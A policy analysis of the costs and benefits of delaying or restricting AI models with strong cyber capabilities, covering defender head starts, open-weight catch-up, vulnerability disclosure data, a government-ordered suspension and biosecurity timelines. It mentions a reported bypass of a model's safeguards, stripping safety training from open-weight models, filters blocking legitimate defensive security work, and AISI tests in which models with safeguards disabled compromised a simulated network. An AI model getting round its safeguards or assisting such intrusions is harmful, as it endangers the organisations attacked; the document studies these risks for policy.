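The head start should end when making outsiders wait another week would lead to more break-ins than it prevents. Suppose each flaw still open when attackers get the model leads to 0.05 break-ins on average, and each week of restricted access leads to two break-ins that outsiders could have prevented with the model. Another week is then worthwhile only if the defenders who already have the model repair at least 40 flaws in that week.

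If defenders start with 1,000 flaws and repair 10 percent a week, their head start does more good than harm for nine weeks. At 3 percent a week, they repair only 30 flaws in the first week, so the head start does more harm than good from the beginning and immediate release would be better. A developer should therefore check how fast its partners are repairing flaws before it extends their exclusive access.

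### Why equal access may favour the attacker

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the same decision as a race between a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, build a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. The attacker can also find the flaw by comparing the repaired software with the old version.

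Each side has an estimated weekly chance of completing each step, which depends on the AI model it uses. With Mythos, for example, an attacker has a 31 percent chance of finding a flaw and a 26 percent chance of turning it into an exploit. A step with a 26 percent chance takes about four weeks on average, and adding up the average times for all the steps gives each side's expected total time. The table applies this to a single flaw, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the older model.

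| | Attacker has a working exploit after | Defender ships a repair after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the older model | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both have Mythos | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Giving Mythos to both attackers and defenders speeds up both, but it saves the attacker more time, and the attacker stays ahead. The defender finishes first only with a head start. Landolt and colleagues assume that even then, a repair takes another 63 days to reach everyone, based on the industry average time to fix a flaw.

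In the full simulation, moving both sides from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos raised the frequency of attacks by about a quarter and barely changed the defender's losses. Giving Mythos to the defender first cut attacks by about a fifth compared with public release. The best head start was about 168 days. Some head start remained the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of runs with randomly varied estimates.

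The 168-day figure is much less reliable than the general result. The weekly chances are estimates that GPT-5.1 made from test results while playing five different experts. The figure also assumes that each week of delay does 5 percent as much harm as a week of attacks on a completely unprotected flaw, which no public data can confirm. Going from one flaw to two raised the best head start from 12 weeks to 24, and real software has far more than two flaws.

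The simulation also has only one defender, who always gets the model first. It therefore leaves out the hospitals and small banks that have to wait for access, and their wait is the main reason to end a head start early.

### How long before others catch up

A head start ends when attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, from the AI progress research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model on its cyber tests matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

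Defenders can't spend all of that time looking for flaws, because users need time to install the repairs. Six to seven months is about 28 weeks. If updates take nine weeks to reach everyone, 19 weeks remain for finding and fixing flaws. A bank that starts with 1,000 flaws and repairs 10 percent of the remaining ones each week would have about 135 left after 19 weeks. At 3 percent a week, it would still have about 560. At the lower end of AISI's range, four months, only about eight weeks would remain for finding and fixing. Landolt and colleagues' 24 weeks would take nearly all of a six-month lag and exceed a four-month one.

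The lag could be longer for a model as far ahead as Mythos. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight developers will match Mythos's jump in capability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, rated the earlier GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders, so a model that does well there may do worse against a well-guarded company.

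Some attackers will catch up sooner than the average. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma's (2026) study for the research organisation RAND, explains that once somebody has demonstrated a capability, it becomes cheaper to reproduce as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. A well-funded government can afford to reproduce it early, and criminals can follow when the cost falls. A model can also leak. City AM's *Why Mythos could destroy Britain's banking industry* says people in a private chat group reportedly got into Mythos on launch day through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

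For cyber capabilities, about six months is a reasonable upper limit on a useful head start for defenders, and it should be shorter if they are slow to make repairs. After that, restricting the closed model mainly keeps it from people who obey the rules.

### The case for wide release

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restriction already holds back defenders more than attackers. In Saxe's view, attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because the companies that run them employ teams to watch for abuse and block it. Attackers can instead download an open-weight model, remove its safety training and train it further for attacks. Saxe adds that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software, so they can check it for flaws before releasing it.

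Tests of open-weight models support part of this. AISI found that safeguards hardly impeded two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It estimated that one long simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with a closed model of similar ability. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the attack tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it.

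R Street illustrates the argument with a bank that has the same model as its attacker. The bank can scan its own source code, which an outsider usually can't see, and once it repairs a flaw, the attacker can never use that flaw again. R Street also cites a test by Aisle, a company that repairs software flaws, in which all eight open-weight models tested detected one of the best-known flaws that Mythos had found.

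That test is weaker than it sounds because Aisle gave the models the relevant piece of code, and spotting a flaw there is much easier than searching an entire operating system for it. R Street's bank has an advantage mainly in finding flaws. It still has to repair them without breaking anything customers depend on, and much of its software comes from other companies that must do the repairs themselves.

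Restriction can also hurt defenders in an emergency. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for CEPA, a policy institute focused on US-European relations, describes how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a library of AI models, during a security test. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. Williamson argues that restrictions will at best delay determined attackers and at worst leave defenders behind them. But a head start is meant to delay attackers, so his objection is strongest against restrictions that also shut out defenders or have no end date.

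Saxe adds that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years without transforming their operations, and that no sudden crisis had appeared by July 2026. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts. But part of it comes from older models, and developers were restricting the strongest ones, so we can't tell from it what would have happened without the restrictions.

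### The case for a head start

Supporters of a head start for defenders think that fixing a weakness takes longer than exploiting it. City AM says that a bank may need months to identify, approve, test and install a fix, while an attacker with AI may find the weak point in hours. Corsi and colleagues argue more generally that an attacker can exploit one existing weakness with little coordination, whereas a defender has to protect many systems and get many people to cooperate.

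Saxe's own list of what lets attackers into most networks includes out-of-date software with known flaws, logins that need only a password, and administration pages open to the internet. Organisations could have fixed these without a new AI model but haven't. If they are this slow to fix known problems, sending them thousands of newly found flaws on the day attackers learn of the same flaws could make them less safe. The same evidence also counts against a long head start, because an organisation that doesn't repair flaws will waste the extra months too.

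Even security fixes can help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the updates. Restrictions on closed models would not have prevented this, because GLM-5.3 is open-weight. Software makers can reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, and a head start gives them time to make that change before attackers have an even better model.

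Anthropic is the most prominent company to have acted on this argument. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company held Mythos back for four months. That is well within the limit set by open-weight models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He also expects the same systems to be among the best tools for defence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in being seen as the careful company, but it also gives up revenue whenever it delays a release.

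Saxe wants wide access to closed models "with monitoring, abuse detection, and rapid response". Anthropic also intends to release its models generally once its safeguards are good enough. They disagree mainly about whether defenders should wait until then, and about open-weight models, which Saxe wants American companies to release more freely.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the delay moves pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the main reasons are to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, which means getting it to behave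 as people intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to the model's public release and also quotes Amodei on a separate pause, for which he gave no length. Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the safety filters it calls misuse classifiers. It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

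Of these measures, the pause in general releases comes closest to giving defenders a head start, provided that selected defenders can use the models in the meantime. The training delay gives defenders no new model, since it postpones the next one for everyone, and it could shorten a later head start. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If Chinese developers kept their pace, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

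Delaying release to improve security and alignment may be worthwhile, because anyone who stole the weights could use the model without its filters, which would end the defenders' head start. Suppose the head start is 26 weeks and the risk of theft is 30 percent. The expected head start is then about 18 weeks. A six-week delay shortens the head start to 20 weeks, so the expected value rises only if the delay cuts the risk of theft to below 9 percent, which would be hard to do in six weeks. But theft would do other damage too, and this calculation leaves out the benefit of better alignment, so the delay could be justified even if the risk stayed above 9 percent.

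Amodei rejects a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Withholding a model used in cyber defence from everyone outside its developer would also deny defenders its help while open-weight developers continue to catch up.

### What evidence would settle the disagreement

The most useful missing figure is how quickly partners repair the flaws they know about. Developers with early-access programmes could publish how many flaws their partners found, how many the partners repaired each week and how many users had installed the repairs. The case for a head start is strong if partners repair around 10 percent of their known flaws a week. At 3 percent, the developer should probably help them to repair faster or let more defenders in.

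Investigators could also report which models attackers used. If nearly all AI-assisted attacks used open-weight models, even when an equally good closed model was publicly available, Saxe would be right that monitoring drives attackers away. If large numbers of attackers used each new closed model as soon as it was generally available, Anthropic's caution would look justified. Attackers who evade monitoring are hard to count, so the reports would need to include evidence from victims' computers as well as developers' records.

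A developer could test the effect of access. If more qualified hospitals and banks apply than it can admit at once, it could admit them in random order and compare those with access to those still waiting on how often they are broken into and how quickly they repair flaws. Repair times would give an answer sooner, because few break-ins would occur in any one month. If the organisations with access repaired flaws much faster, that would be a strong reason to shorten the queue. If they repaired them no faster, the organisations probably need engineers more urgently than earlier access to the model.

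## What delay costs in cyber defence

A software flaw endangers an organisation until the organisation installs a fix. An AI model that finds flaws speeds up the first stage of fixing them and sometimes the later stages too. The harm from delaying the model therefore depends on which stage is slowest.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

Somebody discovers a suspected software flaw. A security engineer reproduces it, judges how serious it is, and reports it privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers write and test a patch, which is a change to the code that removes the flaw, and users install it. By convention, the finder publishes the technical details after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if the maintainers finish one sooner. This gives users time to update before attackers can read how the flaw works.

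Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, gives figures for every stage except installation. Anthropic gave partner organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview and also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse these projects' code, and volunteers maintain many of them. The table covers only serious flaws, those of high or critical severity.

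| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| High or critical in the model's own rating | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic staff | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those assessed | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Disclosed to maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

People had assessed only 28 percent of the model's 6,202 serious findings. If the rest are of similar quality, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are real and serious. The 530 include about 175 flaws that Anthropic sent to maintainers unchecked, at the maintainers' request, so not all of the 530 are among the 1,094. Anthropic had yet to disclose a further 827 confirmed flaws.

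The totals for all severities are much larger. The model had found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 to 281 projects and maintainers had patched 97, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the 90 days had yet to pass, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic also said that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes the 455 flaws that maintainers had not yet patched.

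### Which stage sets the pace

By November the 90 days had passed for everything Anthropic disclosed in May. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the dashboard figures for 2 November, which again cover all severities. The last column averages the change over the 23 weeks between the two dates.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November | Added per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
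| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

Maintainers were receiving more than six reports for every patch they produced. At 23 patches a week, the 4,458 reports still open in November would take almost four years to clear. The real queue is shorter, because some reports are mistaken or duplicates. Even so, maintainers were patching only about 0.5 percent of the open reports each week, compared with 3 percent for the slower bank in the earlier example of a head start.

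Many of the reports were recent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,096 disclosed flaws in early September, so Anthropic probably sent more than half of the November total in the last eight weeks. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws disclosed by early September, maintainers had patched only about 30 percent of those flaws.

A lower count of 217 fixes has had more publicity. It comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and Poireault (2026) repeated it in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The count of 629 is a better measure of how many flaws are gone because it also includes those that maintainers patched without replying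 to Anthropic.

Anthropic calls human checking "the rate limiting step". In October it launched a scanning service that can skip this step, and it sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for them. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of findings listed in the ledger rose from 2,736 to 7,349, while the number marked fixed rose from 202 to 217. The ledger misses many fixes, and projects had little time to act on the new reports. But if checking had been the main obstacle, there would probably have been more than 15 extra fixes after so many reports were sent unchecked.

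Sending unchecked reports also gives maintainers more work. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller scanning project, says the project checks every finding before reporting it and that maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80 percent of its 120 reports. He stands to gain from the comparison, and 120 careful reports are easier to handle than 5,000. The comparison still suggests that spending on checking and patching would do more for open-source software than spending on finding more flaws.

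Installation can take longer than all the earlier stages together. Operators of medical devices and industrial control systems often update them only every few months or years, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a briefing from an industry association. They may need a regulator's approval first, or be unable to shut the equipment down. The briefing also states that attackers exploit 28.3 percent of catalogued flaws within a day of publication, but this figure probably covers only the small share of flaws that attackers exploit at all. It cannot be true of all flaws, because that would mean more than 26,000 such cases this year.

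### What a lost day of discovery costs

If Anthropic had lost the use of Mythos Preview for one week in October, it would have found about 640 fewer flaws in open-source software. But the maintainers would have kept working through the thousands of reports they already had. They would probably have produced the same 23 patches that week, so the lost week would have made little difference to users.

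The exception is a flaw so dangerous that maintainers would deal with it first. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. Each day's delay in finding a flaw like that delays protection by a day. The harm from delay in open-source software therefore comes mostly from the few worst flaws, and it also depends on whether maintainers can tell which those are. In one analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3 percent.

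A firm that repairs its own code loses more from each day of delay, because it can check, patch and ship the fixes itself. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all severities in Firefox 150. That was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, so the older model would have been a poor substitute. Later months would probably bring fewer, since the first scan with a better model picks up flaws that have accumulated for years.

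Firms also repaired flaws quickly with a weaker model that anyone could buy. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning product, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Anthropic says patching was faster than in open-source software largely because firms were fixing their own code. Anthropic has also moved quickly on its own systems, fixing more than 18,000 security issues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though an "issue" may be much smaller than a flaw in code.

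Delay can slow patching as well as the discovery of flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. A partner that loses access to the model would fall behind on repairs even if it already knew of many flaws.

A rough estimate of the break-ins caused by a delay is *F* × *D* × *a*. *F* is the number of flaws that defenders would repair only with the model's help, *D* is the number of weeks the delay postpones those repairs, and *a* is the chance that an attacker uses a given open flaw in a given week. For open-source software, *D* may be close to zero even if the model arrives months late.

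The chance of attack is the hardest of the three to estimate. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. If those flaws had been public for 15 weeks on average, the chance of exploitation was about 1 in 3,300 per flaw per week. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that the flaws were not very dangerous. Another explanation is that most users had installed the patches before attackers could exploit the flaws, which was the programme's aim. Unpublished flaws should be harder to exploit, so 1 in 10,000 per week is a reasonable starting figure for flaws in a firm's own code. That figure will rise as attackers get better models.

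### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

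The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers describing a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that officials feared hostile actors could use such a method for attacks the safeguards should prevent. The fear was reasonable in general, since the safeguards were the main difference between Fable 5 and the restricted model. But relations between the government and Anthropic were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models.

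Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, the company said the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

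On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new safety filter. The filter blocked the reported method in over 99 percent of cases, but also stopped a larger number of harmless programming requests. Anthropic was still working with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

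### What defenders lost in June

Fable 5 was unavailable for just under 19 days and Mythos 5 for at least 14. Defenders lost much less than if they had been left with no AI help, because the directive did not affect Anthropic's other models. Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both remained available. Glasswing partners presumably also kept Mythos Preview, since Anthropic's statement made no exception for it. Partners therefore lost only Mythos 5's advantage over its predecessor for two weeks, and few partners can have come to depend on Mythos 5 in three days.

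Losing Fable 5 probably did even less damage to cyber defence, because Anthropic had set its filters to block requests to search for flaws even when the purpose might be defensive. The loss did disrupt many other users. Axios' *Scoop* reports that automated work stopped partway through and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Some of that work would have made software safer as a by-product, for example by replacing old code.

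Suppose 100 organisations would each have used Mythos 5 to repair 50 flaws that Mythos Preview would have missed. That would leave 5,000 flaws open for an extra two weeks. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack per flaw per week, the formula gives one additional break-in from the suspension. The true number could easily be ten times higher or lower, and one break-in at a hospital or a software supplier can harm thousands of people.

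A better estimate would need weekly counts of the flaws each partner found and repaired before, during and after the suspension, and a record of which model the partner used. Anthropic's dashboard cannot supply these counts because it leaves out the flaws partners find and fix in their own software. Investigators would also have to check whether attackers used any flaw in late June that a partner would have repaired by then without the suspension. Partners outside the United States should be counted separately because they waited longer.

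The benefit of the suspension was probably small as well. Anthropic later tested several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same flaws described in the Amazon report. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used any of them. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with the report can repeat the test. The government could have defended a suspension of a few days while it repeated the test itself. On the public evidence, most of the suspension beyond that looks like a wrongful delay, though perhaps not a very harmful one.

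Suddenly withdrawing a model also does harm that delaying its release does not. A hospital that has seen a model disappear overnight has good reason either to avoid building its defences around one or to pay for a second as a reserve. OpenAI made a broader complaint on 26 June, when the government let it begin a limited preview of GPT-5.6. The company said this kind of review should not become the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders.

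### What attackers could do with the strongest models

The June report involved tasks that weaker models could also do, but in December Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on tasks they could not. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security controls. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, this one contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. The figures come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

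| Model | Completed runs that compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months building the network with a security company and had expected it to withstand attacks for much longer. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did so in April. The newer models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen before in these tests.

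Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore don't show that someone using the public version could break into a well-guarded company. They are a better guide to what an attacker could do with stolen weights or an equally capable open-weight model.

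At $168 a run, an attacker could try 100 networks for less than $17,000. Most attempts might fail against real defenders, but at that price the attacker needs only a few to succeed. If the four- to seven-month lag that AISI measured earlier also holds for this advance, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Hospitals and power companies that update their systems yearly should therefore start now on protections that don't require a patch, such as separating their most important equipment from the rest of the network.

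The two cases also differ in how much withholding a model would hinder an attacker. Losing access to Fable 5 would barely have hindered an attacker who wanted the abilities in the Amazon report, because weaker models had them too. An attacker could be hindered a lot by not having unprotected versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, because the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A developer or regulator can compare a model with weaker or older ones in days, and should do so before deciding to delay or withdraw it.

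### The PHP emergency

In October, defenders and attackers raced over two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could see how to exploit them. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small group of maintainers had known of the problem for two years. In 2026 the security company Calif, with help from AI, built working exploits and reported them to the PHP Foundation, which supports the language. AI helped mainly at the checking stage in this case, by helping to show that an apparently harmless bug was an emergency. That work required building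 an attack, a kind of request that a safety filter is likely to block.

The Foundation and the researchers then spent months preparing patches and getting them to the largest web hosts before a public release on 21 October. The secret held for most of that time, but not to the end:

- On 17 October Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
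- On 20 October details leaked, one day early, according to Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*.
- On 21 October PHP released the patches. Several security companies had already seen attacks by then, and widespread attempts began shortly afterwards.

Many website operators lost more time on the day of the release. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them trying to work out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had been installed. Whittaker writes that mass break-ins did not follow, largely because the big hosts had their patches early and the flaws were hard to exploit. He warns that many servers were still unpatched at the end of October.

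If Calif had got its AI tools a month later, the resulting harm would have depended on how the first attackers learned of the flaws. If they found them independently, they could have spent an extra month attacking servers for which no patch existed, including those of the largest hosts. If they stole the details from somebody involved in preparing the patches, a later discovery by Calif would also have delayed the theft, and the delay would have done much less harm. Whittaker considers both explanations possible. Establishing which is true would provide some of the best available evidence on how much harm delay causes in cyber defence.

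PHP also shows why finding flaws faster does not help if patching them stays slow. Whittaker reports that bug reports to the Foundation are rising while the number of contributors is not. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90. That will put more pressure on maintainers, but where they cannot keep up, attackers will learn of some unpatched flaws two months sooner.

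### A worksheet for estimating the cost of a delay

The worksheet compares the break-ins that a delay causes with those it prevents. In its example, a regulator is considering whether to delay a hypothetical model by four weeks.

| Line | Quantity | How to estimate it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of the delay | The proposed rule or decision | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Time by which repairs slip | Equal to line 1 if firms patch at once, near zero if patches already have a long queue | 4 weeks |
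| 3 | Extra flaws the model would help repair | Compare it with the best model defenders would still have | 20,000 |
| 4 | Weekly chance of attack on each open flaw | Records of attacks on similar flaws | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | Break-ins the delay causes | Line 2 × line 3 × line 4 | 8 |
| 6 | Weekly break-ins by attackers using the model | Abuse reports and tests with safeguards switched on | 3 |
| 7 | Share they could not carry out with another model | Give weaker and open-weight models the same tasks | One-third |
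| 8 | Break-ins the delay prevents | Line 1 × line 6 × line 7 | 4 |

In the example, the delay leads to four more break-ins than it prevents. An analyst should fill in lines 2 to 5 separately for firms that repair their own code and for open-source projects, then add the results. Break-ins on one side should count for more if they would do more damage, for example by hitting hospitals.

Line 7 often determines whether the delay is worthwhile. If two-thirds of the attackers' break-ins depended on the new model, the delay would prevent as many break-ins as it caused, and at any higher share it would be worthwhile. Line 7 is also the quickest estimate to improve, because a developer can test other models on the same tasks before the delay begins.

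## What delay costs in biosecurity

Biosecurity means protecting people from dangerous germs and toxins, whether they spread naturally, by accident or in an attack. AI can speed up several parts of this work, but the rest depends on laboratories, factories and trials. Delaying an AI model by a month therefore seldom delays protection by a full month.

| Protective use | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
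|---|---|---|
| Detecting outbreaks | Spotting unusual patterns in clinic reports, sewage samples and genetic data | Collecting samples, confirming the cause, deciding to act |
| Screening DNA orders | Recognising a dangerous sequence, including an altered one | Updating the software at every company that sells DNA |
| Vaccines | Choosing which part of the germ to show the immune system | Making doses, running trials, approval, vaccinating people |
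| Antibodies | Designing a molecule that attaches to the germ | Laboratory and animal tests, manufacturing, trials, approval |
| Diagnostic tests | Designing a probe that recognises the germ | Checking it on patients' samples, making kits, approval |

Covid-19 testing shows how little a fast design can achieve alone. German researchers had designed a test by mid-January 2020, and the World Health Organization published their instructions. But the kits that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent to state laboratories in early February were faulty, and until 29 February the FDA expected hospital laboratories to get its emergency authorisation before using their own tests. Americans had hardly any testing for most of February, and a better design tool would probably not have changed that.

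### From genome to vaccine in 342 days

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Within two days, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design.

| Stage of the Moderna vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing a trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
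| Early trials, until the main trial began | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Main trial, until the application | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

The review ended in an emergency use authorisation, which lets the FDA allow an unapproved product in a crisis if its likely benefits outweigh its risks. The agency had asked for about two months of safety data after the last dose, much less than it usually wants. Full approval followed on 31 January 2022, so the emergency authorisation gave Americans access to the vaccine more than 13 months earlier.

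Estimates of how many lives Covid vaccines saved differ widely. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated 14.4 million worldwide in one year, or 19.8 million including unreported Covid deaths. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024*, estimated only 2.5 million over almost four years, mainly because they assumed that the virus killed a smaller share of the people it infected. Watson's lower figure averages about 39,000 lives a day, and Ioannidis's averages fewer than 2,000. Starting the whole vaccination campaign a week sooner might therefore have saved between about 13,000 and 280,000 more people.

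Even the lower figure would justify great effort to save a week, but only if factories and clinics had also been ready a week sooner. By the end of December 2020, about 2.8 million Americans had received a first dose, although the government had aimed for 20 million. Poorer countries waited much longer. Watson and colleagues estimated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40 percent of its population by the end of 2021. Those countries would have benefited more from additional factories than from an earlier authorisation in the United States.

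### How much faster design would have changed

If an AI model had designed the Moderna vaccine instantly, it would have saved two days out of 342. The design took only two days because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses. They already knew which protein to use and how to hold it in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. A model that could do that preparatory work quickly for an unfamiliar virus might save years. Researchers have looked for an HIV vaccine for four decades without success, and designing one is a large part of the problem.

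Design time also matters more when regulators already trust the rest of the product. In June 2022 the FDA asked companies to update their Covid boosters for new variants, and two months later it authorised the updated boosters based on human trials of earlier versions and animal data on the new one. Saving a week on design shortens a two-month process by a much larger share than an eleven-month one.

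Companies may also have to redesign antibody treatments quickly. Eli Lilly gave patients its first Covid antibody about three months after its partner AbCellera began searching a survivor's blood for candidates. The FDA authorised it in November 2020, then withdrew permission to use it alone in April 2021 because new variants resisted it. A model that could quickly redesign such an antibody would be valuable, provided regulators did not require a full set of trials for each version.

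### Infecting volunteers on purpose

The main trial took 126 days largely because its organisers had to wait for enough participants to catch Covid in daily life. In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, so they need far fewer people and can get an answer within weeks. In *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020) proposed replacing the main trial with a challenge trial. They would have used young, healthy volunteers, whose risk of dying was low, and tested safety separately in a larger group.

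Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became very ill, and that nobody knew the infection's long-term effects. They also argued that results from people in their twenties might not apply to people in their eighties, who most needed the vaccine. Supporters answered that society lets adults take comparable risks for others, for example by donating a kidney, and that thousands of people had offered to take part.

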